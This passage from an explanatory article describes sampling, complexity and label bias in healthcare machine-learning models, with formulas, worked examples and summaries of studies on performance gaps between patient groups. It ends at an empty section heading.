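# Sampling bias, complexity bias and label bias in healthcare machine learning

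## What are sampling bias, complexity bias and label bias?

Sampling bias, complexity bias and label bias are three faults in medical data that can make a prediction model work worse for one group of patients than for another. Sampling bias occurs when patients enter the dataset non-randomly, making one group more or less likely to be included. Complexity bias occurs when a diagnosis presents differently or more variably in one group, making it harder for a model to learn in that group. Label bias occurs when recorded diagnoses or outcomes are systematically wrong in a way that differs between groups. A group can be any set of patients who share a characteristic such as race, sex, age or insurance status.

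The three names come as a set from *An AI-Guided Data Centric Strategy to Detect and Mitigate Biases*, a 2023 preprint by Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, most of them at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York. They used the three categories to introduce AEquity, a method that compares how much data a model needs for each group. The underlying ideas are older, and other researchers categorize the same problems differently.

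### How a model learns from patients

Most diagnostic models are trained by supervised learning. A developer gathers examples that each pair an input, such as a chest X-ray or data from a health record, with a label, the recorded outcome the model should predict, such as "pneumonia" or "high cost". The model turns each input into a score. A loss function measures how far that score is from the label, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss. Typical algorithms add up the losses of individual patients, as Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) explain in *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine*. A group that makes up 5% of the patients therefore usually contributes only a small part of the total loss, so a model can do badly on that group with little effect on the total.

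A model can also do well on patients it was trained on by memorising them, so developers split the data. They fit the model on a training set, often use a validation set to choose between versions, and keep a test set back until the end. Gulamali and colleagues split their X-rays 60%, 20% and 20% across these sets, with no patient in more than one. The split guards against memorising, but not against faults that run through the whole dataset. If a hospital under-records a disease in one group, a test set drawn at random from its files will under-record it too.

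### How to measure a performance gap

A performance gap is the difference between two groups in how well a model predicts, on some stated measure. The journal version of the Mount Sinai work, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, writes it as

$$|Q(X_A, Y, \hat{Y}) - Q(X_B, Y, \hat{Y})|$$

where $X_A$ and $X_B$ are the patients in the two groups, $Y$ is the label, $\hat{Y}$ is the model's prediction and $Q$ is the measure.

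One common choice for $Q$ is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the 2023 preprint, a model trained without correction had an AUROC for pneumothorax (a lung collapsed by air leaking into the chest) of 0.73 in White patients and 0.68 in Black patients, a gap of 0.05.

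The AUROC is calculated without a cut-off, but a clinic usually needs one to decide which scores count as "ill". With a cut-off, we can calculate the false negative rate, which is the share of ill patients whom the model calls healthy. If 200 patients in a group have pneumonia and the model calls 50 of them healthy, the rate is 25%. The true positive rate is the share of ill patients whom the model correctly calls ill, which is 75% in this example. Xu and colleagues illustrate it with an intensive-care alarm for sepsis, which would be fair on this measure if it caught the same share of eventual sepsis cases among Black and White patients.

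The two measures can give different results. A model might rank patients equally well within each group but give everyone in one group somewhat lower scores. The AUROC gap would then be zero, but a single cut-off for all patients would miss more of the ill people in the lower-scoring group.

Both measures also have a weakness that matters a great deal for label bias. In their definitions, "ill" means "labelled ill", because $Y$ is the label and not the true outcome, which is the condition or need that the label is supposed to record. Gulamali and colleagues therefore separate "performance-affecting" bias, which appears as a gap in $Q$, from "performance-invariant" bias, which does not. Their example of performance-invariant bias is a model that predicts healthcare costs equally well for Black and White patients, and so shows no performance gap, even though the Black patients it flags as high-cost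 are sicker than the White patients it flags.

### The three definitions

In the 2023 preprint, sampling bias "arises when there is non-random sampling of patients" and makes one group more or less likely than another to enter the data. Its example is a dataset with too few Black patients diagnosed with pneumothorax. Outside radiology, Xu and colleagues cite Face2Gene, a program that recognises Down syndrome from photographs of faces. It was 80% accurate in Caucasian patients and 36.8% accurate in African patients, which they attribute to unrepresentative training data.

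Complexity bias has a less settled definition. The preprint's main text describes a group that "presents more heterogeneously with a diagnosis", so that the same label covers a wider range of appearances in that group and the model generalises worse. The worked example, in a figure caption, is edema, a build-up of fluid that is visible on chest X-rays. According to the caption, edema presents more heterogeneously in the general population than in each subgroup. This is a different claim, because if two groups each had their own uniform presentation, the pooled population would be more varied than either group, even though neither group was more varied than the other. The term therefore has to cover both greater variety within one group and differences between groups, which need not occur together.

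Label bias, in the preprint's words, occurs "when labels are placed incorrectly at different rates for different groups". The example is that Black patients are more often labeled as needing few healthcare resources than White patients with the same number of illnesses, because they have had less access to care. This fits the definition only loosely, since the recorded costs may be accurate. Cost is a proxy label, one that measures something other than the true outcome, and it reflects need less accurately in one group. A radiologist who overlooks pneumonia more often in one group, by contrast, puts an error in the record. In both cases the label systematically misrepresents the true outcome, so it is reasonable to group them together, but a search for data-entry mistakes would find only the radiologist's.

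*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses an invented example to show why it is useful to distinguish between these biases. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses more smiles in women than in men. She collects more pictures of women until the numbers are equal, and the detector improves. A colleague has a model that rates job candidates and seldom recommends women. It was trained on scores that people assigned. He also collects more data on women, but the model doesn't improve. More data helped the smile detector because it had been trained on too few pictures of women. The hiring model's labels were biased, so more examples from the same source had the same bias.

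### Where the scheme came from

Of the three categories, only sampling bias appears in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019), whose categories Gulamali and colleagues say they follow. The survey attributes sampling bias to "non-random sampling of subgroups", which is nearly the wording in their preprint. Complexity bias and label bias are not among the 23 kinds of bias listed in an early text of the survey or the 19 numbered in a revised text.

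Even sampling bias has a slightly different meaning in the survey. Mehrabi and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary study of pasta and body mass index in three subgroups: people who do not exercise, people with normal activity and athletes. Within each subgroup, people who eat more pasta tend to have a lower index. Pooling the subgroups in equal numbers reverses the trend, and if the next study samples one subgroup more heavily, the pooled trend almost vanishes. The harm in this example is an unstable conclusion about the whole population, whereas the Mount Sinai team is concerned with a model that predicts badly for the group with few patients.

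The survey's closest equivalents to the two missing biases are aggregation bias and measurement bias, which it takes from Suresh and Guttag. Aggregation bias means applying one model to groups that need different ones. The standard example is HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes whose levels differ in complicated ways between ethnic groups and between the sexes. Measurement bias comes from how variables are chosen and recorded, as when a tool for predicting reoffending uses arrests as a proxy for crime even though the police watch some communities more closely. The three-way scheme seems to be the Mount Sinai team's own arrangement of older ideas.

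### Other names for similar faults

Three further schemes cover much of the same ground. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, distinguish population shift, prevalence shift and annotation shift in chest X-ray data. A year later Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, described disparities in prevalence, presentation and annotation, and tied each to a different causal route between a patient's group and the label. Suresh and Guttag originally named six sources of harm, of which representation, aggregation and measurement bias are the relevant ones here. (The 2021 conference version, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, counts seven.)

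| Scheme | Who is in the data | How common the disease is | How the disease looks | How it is labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulamali and colleagues | Sampling bias | No separate name | Complexity bias | Label bias |
| Bernhardt and colleagues | Population shift | Prevalence shift | No separate name | Annotation shift |
| Jones and colleagues | No separate name; selection can cause any of their disparities | Prevalence disparity | Presentation disparity | Annotation disparity |
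| Suresh and Guttag | Representation bias | No separate name | Aggregation bias | Measurement bias |

The columns are approximate, and the first two are the easiest to confuse. Underrepresentation refers to how few patients from a group are in the data, while prevalence is the share of the group's patients who have the disease. Suppose a dataset holds 10,000 patients from group A and 1,000 from group B, and 5% of each group has a pneumothorax. Group B is underrepresented, prevalence is equal, and the model trains on 500 ill patients from A and 50 from B. Now suppose the dataset holds 5,000 patients from each group, with the disease in 10% of A and 1% of B. The model again trains on 500 ill patients from A and 50 from B, but neither group is underrepresented. Balanced sampling, which means training on equal numbers of patients from each group, would even out the number of ill patients in the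 first dataset but would not change the second.

It is unclear which of these situations the preprint's pneumothorax example describes. There may be too few Black patients with the diagnosis because the dataset has few Black patients, because few of them have the disease, or because their diagnoses often go unrecorded, which would be label bias.

Unlike a shortage of patients, a difference in prevalence also changes the correct prediction. An ambiguous sign should be given a higher probability of disease in a group where the disease is more common. Jones and colleagues give the example of detecting Alzheimer's disease on brain scans, where a model should use age because it is a recognised risk factor. Differences in prevalence can be large in real datasets. In CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, Bernhardt and colleagues report that the label "no finding" applies to 7% of White,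 9% of Asian and 9% of Black women over 40, and to 15% of White, 14% of Asian and 21% of Black women under 40. A single cut-off for all of these patients can be expected to produce unequal error rates, however many patients there are in each group.

The other columns leak as well:

- Representation bias can occur without any non-random sampling. Suresh and Guttag point out that a minority making up 5% of the true population will still be only about 5% of a perfectly random sample, and the model will probably be less reliable for it. By the preprint's definition that is not sampling bias, though the group is just as short of data.
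- Population shift includes groups that differ in make-up, for instance in age, as well as groups that differ in size.
- Aggregation bias and presentation disparities concern differences between groups. Neither requires one group to be more varied than another, which is what the preprint's main text asks of complexity bias.
- Measurement bias covers inputs as well as labels. Xu and colleagues mention pulse oximeters, the fingertip devices that estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin: low oxygen went unnoticed about three times as often in Black patients because dark skin responds differently to the light. A model fed those readings would inherit the fault, and the three-way scheme has no obvious place for it.
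- An annotation disparity need not be a mistake. Jones and colleagues describe doctors who take age into account when they diagnose osteoporosis, so that two patients with similar scans properly receive different labels.

### Bias in the dataset and error from the algorithm

Jones and colleagues distinguish dataset bias from algorithmic bias, a distinction the three-way scheme leaves out. They define dataset bias as whatever "even a 'perfect' model" would reproduce after learning from the data, and algorithmic bias as error that an imperfect model adds. Mehrabi and colleagues similarly define algorithmic bias as bias that is absent from the input data and "added purely by the algorithm", for example through the choice of what to optimise.

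Label bias is clearly a problem with the dataset. If pneumonia is labelled "no finding" more often in one group, a model that learns the labels better will repeat that error more closely.

Underrepresentation is harder to place, and the formal condition that Jones and colleagues set for an unbiased dataset helps:

$$P(Y \mid X_Z, X_A, S) = P(Y \mid X_Z, S)$$

Here $X_Z$ stands for the visible signs of disease in an image, $X_A$ for features that reveal the patient's group, and $S$ for selection into the dataset. The equation requires that once the signs of disease are known, the group-revealing features carry no further information about the label. It does not include the number of patients per group, so a dataset with 10,000 patients from one group and 50 from another can satisfy it. Any performance gap would then count as algorithmic bias. Jones and colleagues do refer to "algorithmic bias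 leading to worse performance in underrepresented populations", whereas Gulamali and colleagues list the same problem under dataset bias.

The disagreement is mostly about whether to name the cause or the mechanism. The cause is a shortage of patients in the dataset, which does damage only because a real learner cannot work out the correct rule from so few. This is why "perfect" has to mean perfect knowledge of the population behind the data, since a model that makes no errors on its 50 training patients may have memorised them. Imagining a dataset a thousand times larger, with the same proportions, separates the cases fairly well. The small group would then have 50,000 patients, and a sufficiently flexible model should learn to diagnose them, but biased labels would be as biased as before.

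Collecting more data from the same source does not fix every sampling bias, though. Jones and colleagues describe a skin-lesion dataset that includes only people who could get to a dermatology clinic. If access differs by race, the dataset can show a link between race and disease that does not exist in the wider population. Even a perfect learner would pick up this link, because the bias is in the dataset, and adding more patients from the same clinic would not remove it. "Sampling bias" therefore covers both having too little data and sampling non-randomly.

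There are similarly two kinds of complexity bias. When a disease takes more forms in one group, more examples should help. When the same image means different things in different groups and nothing in the input reveals the group, the model cannot determine which meaning applies, however much data it is trained on. Statisticians express this distinction by splitting a model's error into parts that shrink with more data and parts that do not.

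## How does each bias add to the errors made in one group?

A model's error has three parts. Estimator variance is error that arises because a different sample of training patients would have produced a different model. Estimator bias is error that remains on average across many such samples, because the typical model differs from the best possible predictor. Irreducible error is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the available inputs. Estimator bias is a technical term, and a model can have a lot of it even when its data has no faults.

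In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) applied this division to each group separately and compared the results. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) adapted it to medicine in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*. Their version separates the true outcome from the recorded label, so it can show the effect of label bias.

### The formula

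For the patients in one group $g$,

$$\underbrace{E\big[(\hat{Y}_D - T)^2\big]}_{\text{expected squared error}} = \underbrace{E\big[(\bar{Y} - p^*)^2\big]}_{\text{squared estimator bias}} + \underbrace{E\big[(\hat{Y}_D - \bar{Y})^2\big]}_{\text{estimator variance}} + \underbrace{E\big[(T - p^*)^2\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}}$$

- $D$ is the training set, and $\hat{Y}_D$ is the probability of disease that a model trained on $D$ gives a patient.
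- $T$ is the true outcome, 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one. ($Y$ still stands for the recorded label.)
- $\bar{Y}$ is the prediction for the same patient averaged over all the training sets that the developer might have drawn.
- $p^*$ is the best possible prediction, which is the share of people in group $g$ with exactly the same inputs who are truly ill.
- $E$ is an average over the patients in the group and, where $D$ appears, over training sets too.

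Suppose that 30% of the people with the same inputs as a certain patient are ill, so $p^*$ is 0.3, and that three equally likely training sets would give predictions of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The average prediction is 0.4, so the squared estimator bias is 0.01. The variance is about 0.027. The irreducible error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because nobody can tell from these inputs which 30% are ill. The total error is about 0.247, of which 0.21 would remain even with a perfect model.

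The gap between groups A and B is then

$$\big|(S_A - S_B) + (V_A - V_B) + (N_A - N_B)\big|$$

where $S$ is a group's squared estimator bias, $V$ its estimator variance and $N$ its irreducible error. These differences can cancel out. Group A might have too few patients and group B poorer inputs, and the model would show no gap even though both groups could do better.

The simple sum is specific to squared error, as *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) notes. Chen and colleagues extend it to ordinary error rates and to false negative and false positive rates, but only by weighting the variance and the irreducible error, and the weight on variance can be negative. When most training sets lead to the wrong prediction for a patient, variance lowers the error rate for that patient because an unstable model is occasionally right. Heskes (2025) later proved in *Bias-variance decompositions*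 that no clean decomposition exists for a measure that counts each prediction as simply right or wrong. The theorem does not cover the AUROC. The three parts still help explain what causes a gap in false negative rates, but they do not add up as neatly as they do for squared error.

### Which parts each bias affects

Having few patients from a group can raise estimator bias and variance but never irreducible error, as Petersen and colleagues point out. Variance rises because a model fitted to 50 patients depends heavily on which 50 are sampled. Estimator bias rises when a single model cannot fit both groups well. Training then fits the larger group more closely, because that group contributes most of the total loss, and the smaller group's predictions are wrong in the same direction whichever patients are sampled. Adding patients does not change irreducible error, which depends on how much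 the inputs reveal about the disease.

Neither rise is inevitable. If the same signs indicate disease in both groups, the model can learn most of what it needs for the smaller group from patients in the larger one.

Unrepresentative sampling also raises estimator bias, as in the skin-lesion dataset drawn only from people who could reach a clinic. If the test patients come from the same clinic, the measured error will be misleading.

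Complexity bias can increase all three parts of the error. When a disease takes many forms in one group, the model has fewer examples of each form to learn from, so variance is higher. A model too simple to represent all the forms also has more estimator bias. Irreducible error is higher when the inputs contain less information about the disease. According to Petersen and colleagues, this can happen because the inputs are noisier, as when breast tissue obscures part of a chest X-ray, or because the outcome depends on something unmeasured, such as hormone levels, which fluctuate more in women.

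Both of these stretch the term "complexity bias", because blurring the image of a disease that always looks the same doesn't make its presentation more varied. But it does make the disease harder to learn, and it fits better here than under sampling or label bias.

When an image means different things in two groups and the model cannot distinguish the groups, the resulting error counts as estimator bias in the formula, even though it looks irreducible. This is because $p^*$ is the best prediction given both the inputs and the patient's group. Adding the patient's group to the model's inputs would remove this error, but would not help with a blurred image.

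Label errors affect the estimator's bias and variance because they distort what the model learns. They don't change the irreducible error for the true outcome $T$, since a missed diagnosis in the patient's file doesn't alter what the X-ray shows. They also distort the measured error, because the test set compares predictions with the recorded label $Y$ rather than with $T$.

Label errors do more harm when they are systematic than when they are random. Suppose that 10% of the labels in one group are wrong by chance. A patient with a 90% chance of being ill now has an 82% chance of an "ill" label, so a model with enough data would still classify the patient as ill. But a model that always predicted the true outcome would appear to be wrong 10% of the time, and the group would show a performance gap that isn't real. Systematic errors shift the boundary the model learns between ill and healthy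 patients, and testing can't reveal the shift if the test set has the same errors.

Chen and colleagues leave biased labels out of their analysis and treat the recorded outcome as the truth. Anyone who applies their method to data with random label errors will count those errors as irreducible, and may look for better inputs instead of correcting the group's labels.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Assume that the model learns each group separately, so that patients from one group teach it nothing about the other, and that the error in each group is

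$$\text{error} = \text{floor} + \frac{k}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of training patients from that group. The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited data, which is the irreducible error plus any estimator bias that more data would not remove. The constant $k$ measures how hard the group is to learn. If $k$ is four times as large, the model needs four times as many patients to reach the same error. Group A always has a floor of 0.10 and a $k$ of 100.

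| Group B differs in | Patients from A | Patients from B | Error in A | Error in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patients only | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.111 | 0.200 | 0.089 |
| Nothing, once numbers are equal | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| More varied presentation ($k$ = 400) | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| More varied presentation ($k$ = 400) | 2,000 | 8,000 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
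| Less informative inputs (floor = 0.15) | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Less informative inputs (floor = 0.15) | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0.1002 | 0.1502 | 0.05 |

When the groups differ only in their number of patients, using equal numbers gives them the same error, though group A's error rises slightly, from 0.111 to 0.12. Adding 8,000 patients from group B without dropping any from group A would bring both groups' error to 0.111.

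If group A makes up 90% of the population, the average error is 0.12 for both the 9,000/1,000 split and the equal one. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) derives the split with the lowest average error, which here is 7,500 from group A and 2,500 from group B. The error is then about 0.113 in group A and 0.14 in group B, for an average of 0.116. So even a developer who cared only about the average error should give group B more than 10% of the data.

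When the disease is more varied in group B, equal numbers of patients from each group leave a gap of 0.06 between the groups' errors. Taking four times as many patients from B as from A closes the gap, but with 10,000 patients in total, half of the reduction comes from increasing group A's error. To lower group B's error to 0.12 while keeping 5,000 patients from group A, the developer would need 20,000 patients from group B.

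With less informative inputs, the gap stays at 0.05 however many patients the developer adds, as long as the groups stay equal in size. Gulamali and colleagues recommend balanced sampling for sampling bias and collecting data from the disadvantaged group for complexity bias. In this example, either a larger $k$ or a higher floor in group B could be taken for complexity bias. Collecting more data from B works well if B has the larger $k$. If B has the higher floor, more data can lower its error towards 0.15 but not below it.

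Real learning curves are less simple than the example's $k/n$. Chen and colleagues and Rolf and colleagues both use a power law, in which the shrinking part of the error is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$; the example sets $\beta$ to 1. When Rolf and colleagues fitted this law to results on photographs of skin lesions, the exponent for the group's own sample size was 0.20 in patients aged 55 and over and 0.13 in younger patients. With an exponent of 0.20, halving that part of the error takes 32 times as many patients, compared with twice as many in the example. Rolf and colleagues warn against taking the exact values literally, because quite different parameters can fit the same data, but closing a gap by collecting more data may take far more patients than the example suggests.

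The assumption that the model learns each group separately matters even more. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained models on mixed data, then trained them further on 11 datasets of the same size in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. On chest X-rays, the model was equally accurate for older patients whether or not the further training included any. On skin images from several sources, the model was almost 10% less accurate on one source when the further training included no images from that source. They propose that a group's share matters when the model already represents the groups very differently inside its network, which is roughly what the worked example assumes. The first round of training included some patients from every group, so the chest X-ray result doesn't show that a developer can safely leave a group out altogether.

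### The same example with biased labels

For biased labels, counting misclassified patients is easier than calculating squared errors. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are ill. The records correctly identify all the ill patients in group A but list 50 of those in group B as healthy, and a model trained on these records learns to classify such patients as healthy.

In group A the model finds 160 of the 200 labelled cases, and in group B it finds 120 of the 150 labelled cases. The measured true positive rate is therefore 80% in both groups. But group B actually has 200 ill patients, and the model finds only 120 of them, or 60%. The false negative rate in group B is 40%, twice the rate in group A.

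A model that also found 40 of the 50 unrecorded cases would find 80% of all true cases in group B, but those 40 correct detections would count as false alarms on the test set.

The example assumes that the model learns the labelling errors, which does not always happen. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) tested this by changing the labels of 25% of the ill patients in one group to "healthy", the same share as in the example. They did this for 11 combinations of an image dataset and a patient characteristic, trained ten models on each, and tested the models on correct labels. Accuracy for the mislabelled group fell more when the images made it easy to tell which group a patient belonged to. They found no significant loss where a model trained to identify the group had an AUROC below 0.9. Models trained to identify a patient's sex had an AUROC of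 at least 0.98 on chest X-rays but only 0.64 on one set of retinal photographs.

They explain the pattern with a standard identity from probability:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_a P(Y \mid X, a)\,P(a \mid X)$$

Here $P(a \mid X)$ is the probability that a patient with image $X$ belongs to group $a$. If the image reveals the group, the model can learn a separate rule for each group, including a bad rule for the mislabelled one. Otherwise, the model has to learn one blended rule, and the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones.

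Jones and Glocker chose the mislabelled patients at random. If clinicians instead tend to miss patients who share a visible feature, such as milder disease, a model could probably learn the error from that feature without identifying the patients' group.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) compared the effects of label bias and underrepresentation in experiments on data that included chest X-rays. Label bias had a considerably larger effect on the gap in true positive rates between groups, mostly because the rate fell in the disadvantaged group. Even weak label bias had a sizable effect.

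### When equal performance is impossible

Chen and colleagues also prove a short proposition. If irreducible error differs between two groups, no model can perform equally well in both unless it gets additional information or has more estimator bias or variance than the best possible predictor. To see why, suppose that group B has the higher irreducible error. For the gap to be zero,

$$(S_A + V_A) - (S_B + V_B) = N_B - N_A$$

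The best possible predictor has no estimator bias or variance in either group, so the left side of the equation is zero and can't equal the right side, which is positive. Any model that satisfies the equation must have at least $N_B - N_A$ of avoidable error in group A.

When the inputs are less informative for group B, the error there is 0.17 with 5,000 patients from that group. The developer could raise group A's error to the same level by training on only about 1,430 of its patients, but this would not help anyone in group B. Petersen and colleagues call this "leveling down" and consider it particularly hard to defend in medicine. They point out that methods that force equal error rates will level down whenever the task is harder in one group.

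The proposition has three limits. Irreducible error is fixed only for the current inputs, so a new blood test or a better scan could reduce it. Most real models also fall short of the best possible predictor, so part of the gap between groups may come from estimator bias or variance, which a developer can reduce without harming anyone. Finally, the proposition covers only one measure at a time. A clinic can equalise false negative rates by using a lower cut-off for group B, but group B will then get more false alarms.

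Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, developed a way to calculate an upper bound on the accuracy that any classifier could reach under a given fairness requirement, even with unlimited data and computing power. On standard datasets about income and reoffending, existing fairness methods came close to this bound, so a better algorithm could gain little. When groups had different patterns of missing values, the inherent disparity grew and the same methods worked much less well. This supports Chen and colleagues' view that some gaps call for better information about patients rather than a better algorithm.

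Chen and colleagues reached that conclusion about some of their own clinical data. They used notes from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict which of 25,879 patients at a Boston hospital would die there, and compared error rates across five self-reported ethnic groups. Group size did not explain the differences in error. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate although they made up only about 3% of the data, compared with 71% for White patients. Death rates didn't explain the differences either, since Hispanic and Black patients had similar death rates (10.3% and 10.9%) but very different error rates.

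Some of the gaps shrank as they added training data. Among cancer patients, however, the error rate ranged from 0.12 in Hispanic patients to 0.30 in the group recorded as "Other", and they estimated that more notes would not reduce it. They recommended adding laboratory results and more detailed histories instead, but did not test whether that would narrow the gap. The dataset has only 832 Hispanic patients in all, so the 0.12 figure probably comes from a small number of cancer patients.

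## When does non-random sampling of patients make a model worse for a group?

Non-random sampling can make a model worse for a group in three ways. First, the dataset may include too few patients from the group. Second, it may include many, but only those who reached a hospital, had a test or left complete records, and these patients may differ from the rest of the group. Third, the share of ill patients within the group may be higher or lower in the data than in the population. These problems often occur together, but they need different fixes, and fixing one can cause another.

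### Too few patients from a group

In the clearest early experiment on shortage, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, 2020) trained a neural network to recognise 14 diseases on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. They varied the share of women in the training images (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%) and kept the total number of images the same. They repeated this on 20 random splits of the data and tested each model on women and men separately. Both sexes had the same number of ill patients for each disease, so a difference in prevalence can't explain the results.

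The model performed worse for each sex when it had trained only on the other. Even when the minority sex made up 25% of the training set, the average AUROC for that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced set. The overall pattern held for three network designs and in a second dataset, CheXpert. But raising a sex's share from 50% to 100% made no significant difference to performance for that sex, although it doubled the number of those patients in the training set. X-rays of men can apparently replace many of the missing X-rays of women, provided that the training set includes enough women for the model to learn how they differ.

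A shortage of women in the training data did not explain every gap. Petersen and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that for pneumothorax and pleural thickening (thickening of the lining around the lungs), even models trained only on women did worse in women than in men. With balanced data, the gap for these two diseases was wider, presumably because men's results improved once the training data included men. No disease clearly showed the reverse pattern. Breast tissue in the image is one possible cause of the worse results in women.

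Brain scans gave a different result. *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging* (Petersen, Feragen and colleagues, 2022) trained models to tell people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people on MRI scans. Each training and validation set had 379 people, 34.1% of them with Alzheimer's, and the share of women again ranged from 0% to 100%. The study tested the models on balanced sets of 100 people like those in the training data, and on 514 people with mild cognitive impairment, where the task was to predict who would develop Alzheimer's within five years.

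A convolutional neural network, which learns which features of a scan to use, did slightly better for both sexes as the share of women rose. The trend was significant only in people with mild impairment, for AUROC in men and for accuracy in both sexes. The researchers also fitted a logistic regression, a much simpler model, to age and three brain volumes chosen in advance. The logistic regression outperformed the neural network, and the mix of women and men had no significant effect on its performance.

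Two differences between chest X-rays and brain scans may explain the contrast. Petersen and colleagues argued in 2023 that men's and women's brain scans look more alike than their chest X-rays do, especially after software has aligned every brain to a common template. A model can then learn nearly as much about women from a man's brain scan as from a woman's. And if the signs of a disease are the same in both sexes but noisier in men, the model learns more from a woman's scan than from a man's, even about men.

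The reason women's scans would be clearer is less certain. The 2022 paper cites evidence that the brain degenerates faster in women once doctors suspect the disease, which would make their scans more distinctive. But it also suggests that women are diagnosed at an earlier stage, which should have the opposite effect. The trends were weak and came from 50 training runs on overlapping sets of people. I think they are decent evidence that a group's share of the training data may not matter much, but poor evidence that a model improves for men when women replace them in that data.

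### Balanced sampling and reweighting

If a dataset has 9,000 patients from group A and 1,000 from group B, a developer who can't collect more data can balance the groups in a few ways. Undersampling discards 8,000 patients from A, leaving 1,000 in each group. Oversampling repeats patients from B until each group has 9,000 entries. Reweighting keeps the data unchanged but multiplies the loss for each patient in B by nine, which gives both groups the same influence on training.

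All of these methods can reduce estimator bias in group B, but they don't add any information about it. They may even increase estimator variance for the group, because a model that counts each of the 1,000 patients nine times depends more heavily on which 1,000 are in the sample. Some methods invent new patients by interpolating between real ones, but Xu and colleagues warn that this is hard to do without overfitting because health records are so complicated. They think the best solution is to plan carefully and collect more data.

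According to Petersen and colleagues, techniques for adapting a model to underrepresented groups have had limited success in medicine and have often lowered performance overall. They recommend choosing a remedy based on the cause of the problem. For estimator bias, they suggest a more flexible model, separate rules for each group or extra inputs. For high variance, they suggest including more patients from the group, or adding constraints that stop the model from fitting individual patients' quirks.

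### Patients who never enter the data

When the patients in a dataset differ from those outside it, as in the skin-lesion data from a dermatology clinic, the harm depends on what determined who got in. Let $S = 1$ mean that a patient is in the dataset. If inclusion depends only on the inputs $X$ that the model sees, then

$$P(Y \mid X, S = 1) = P(Y \mid X)$$

and the included patients teach the model the right rule, though it may have seen too few examples of some kinds of patient to apply the rule well. If inclusion also depends on something outside $X$ that is related to the outcome, the equation fails.

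Suppose that a hospital has blood results only for patients whom a doctor chose to test. If the doctor decided from symptoms in the record, the equation holds. If the doctor decided from how ill the patient looked, and nobody wrote that down, the tested patients are sicker than untested patients with identical records. A model trained on them will overestimate the risk for everyone else. (Selective testing does a different kind of damage when the hospital counts untested patients as healthy, since their labels may then be wrong.)

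In *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (preprint 2024, journal version 2025), Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues measured how much harm such selection can do. The outcomes of patients who drop out of a real study are unknown, so the team simulated the selection. They used a fully synthetic dataset, 70,692 responses to a US telephone survey (to predict diabetes) and 20,352 Mexican patient records (to predict COVID-19). They hid the outcomes of 5% to 40% of the patients, trained a neural network on the rest and compared its AUROC on all patients with its AUROC on patients like those it had trained on.

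| Dataset | Average fall in AUROC | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Just over 7% | 22% |
| Diabetes survey | 3% | More than 10% |
| COVID-19 records | 2% | More than 6% |

The synthetic figures come from an unusually harsh test. Patients were included only if their outcome differed from the result of a second, unrelated rule. Predicting the opposite of that rule is therefore right for every included patient and wrong for every excluded one. As expected, models trained on such data did almost perfectly on included patients and little better than chance on the others. In the real datasets, where inclusion depended only on the patients' features, the performance gap between included and excluded patients averaged 5% to 8% for COVID-19 and 15% to 33% for diabetes, depending on the method used to correct for selection.

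Methods that correct for non-random sampling often failed. A common one is inverse probability weighting, which gives each patient a weight of one divided by the estimated chance of being included. A patient with a 10% chance counts ten times, to stand in for nine similar patients who are missing. If the estimated chance is 1%, one patient counts a hundred times and training becomes unstable. If it is zero, the data contain no such patients to weight. Chauhan and colleagues tested this method and several alternatives on three datasets. In each dataset, imputing the missing outcomes gave the worst results, and at least one other correction also did worse than no correction.

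Their solution is to predict risk only for patients who resemble those in the study. One network learns to recognise these patients, a second predicts their risk, and clinicians deal with the rest. On the two real datasets, a version with two separate networks had an AUROC within 0.005 of the AUROC for patients like those in the study. But the comparison with other methods favours this one, because its score covers only the patients it accepts, while theirs cover everyone. The result mainly shows that the first network can recognise who was included in the study.

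The method may be safer than guessing, but it doesn't improve predictions for people the study missed. If they belong mostly to one disadvantaged group, that group gets no benefit from the model, a concern the paper raises. The first network also has to train on the records of excluded patients, which is possible for people who dropped out of a study but not for people who never reached a hospital.

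Selection is sometimes harmless. If the excluded patients are all obvious cases, far from the boundary between "ill" and "healthy", a model trained without them will still classify them correctly. Correcting for the selection can then only make the model worse, so Chauhan and colleagues advise developers always to train an uncorrected model for comparison. The comparison requires outcomes for at least some patients from the wider population, but *Machine learning for medical imaging* notes that developers commonly test on a random part of the data they already have.

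### Patients dropped for incomplete records

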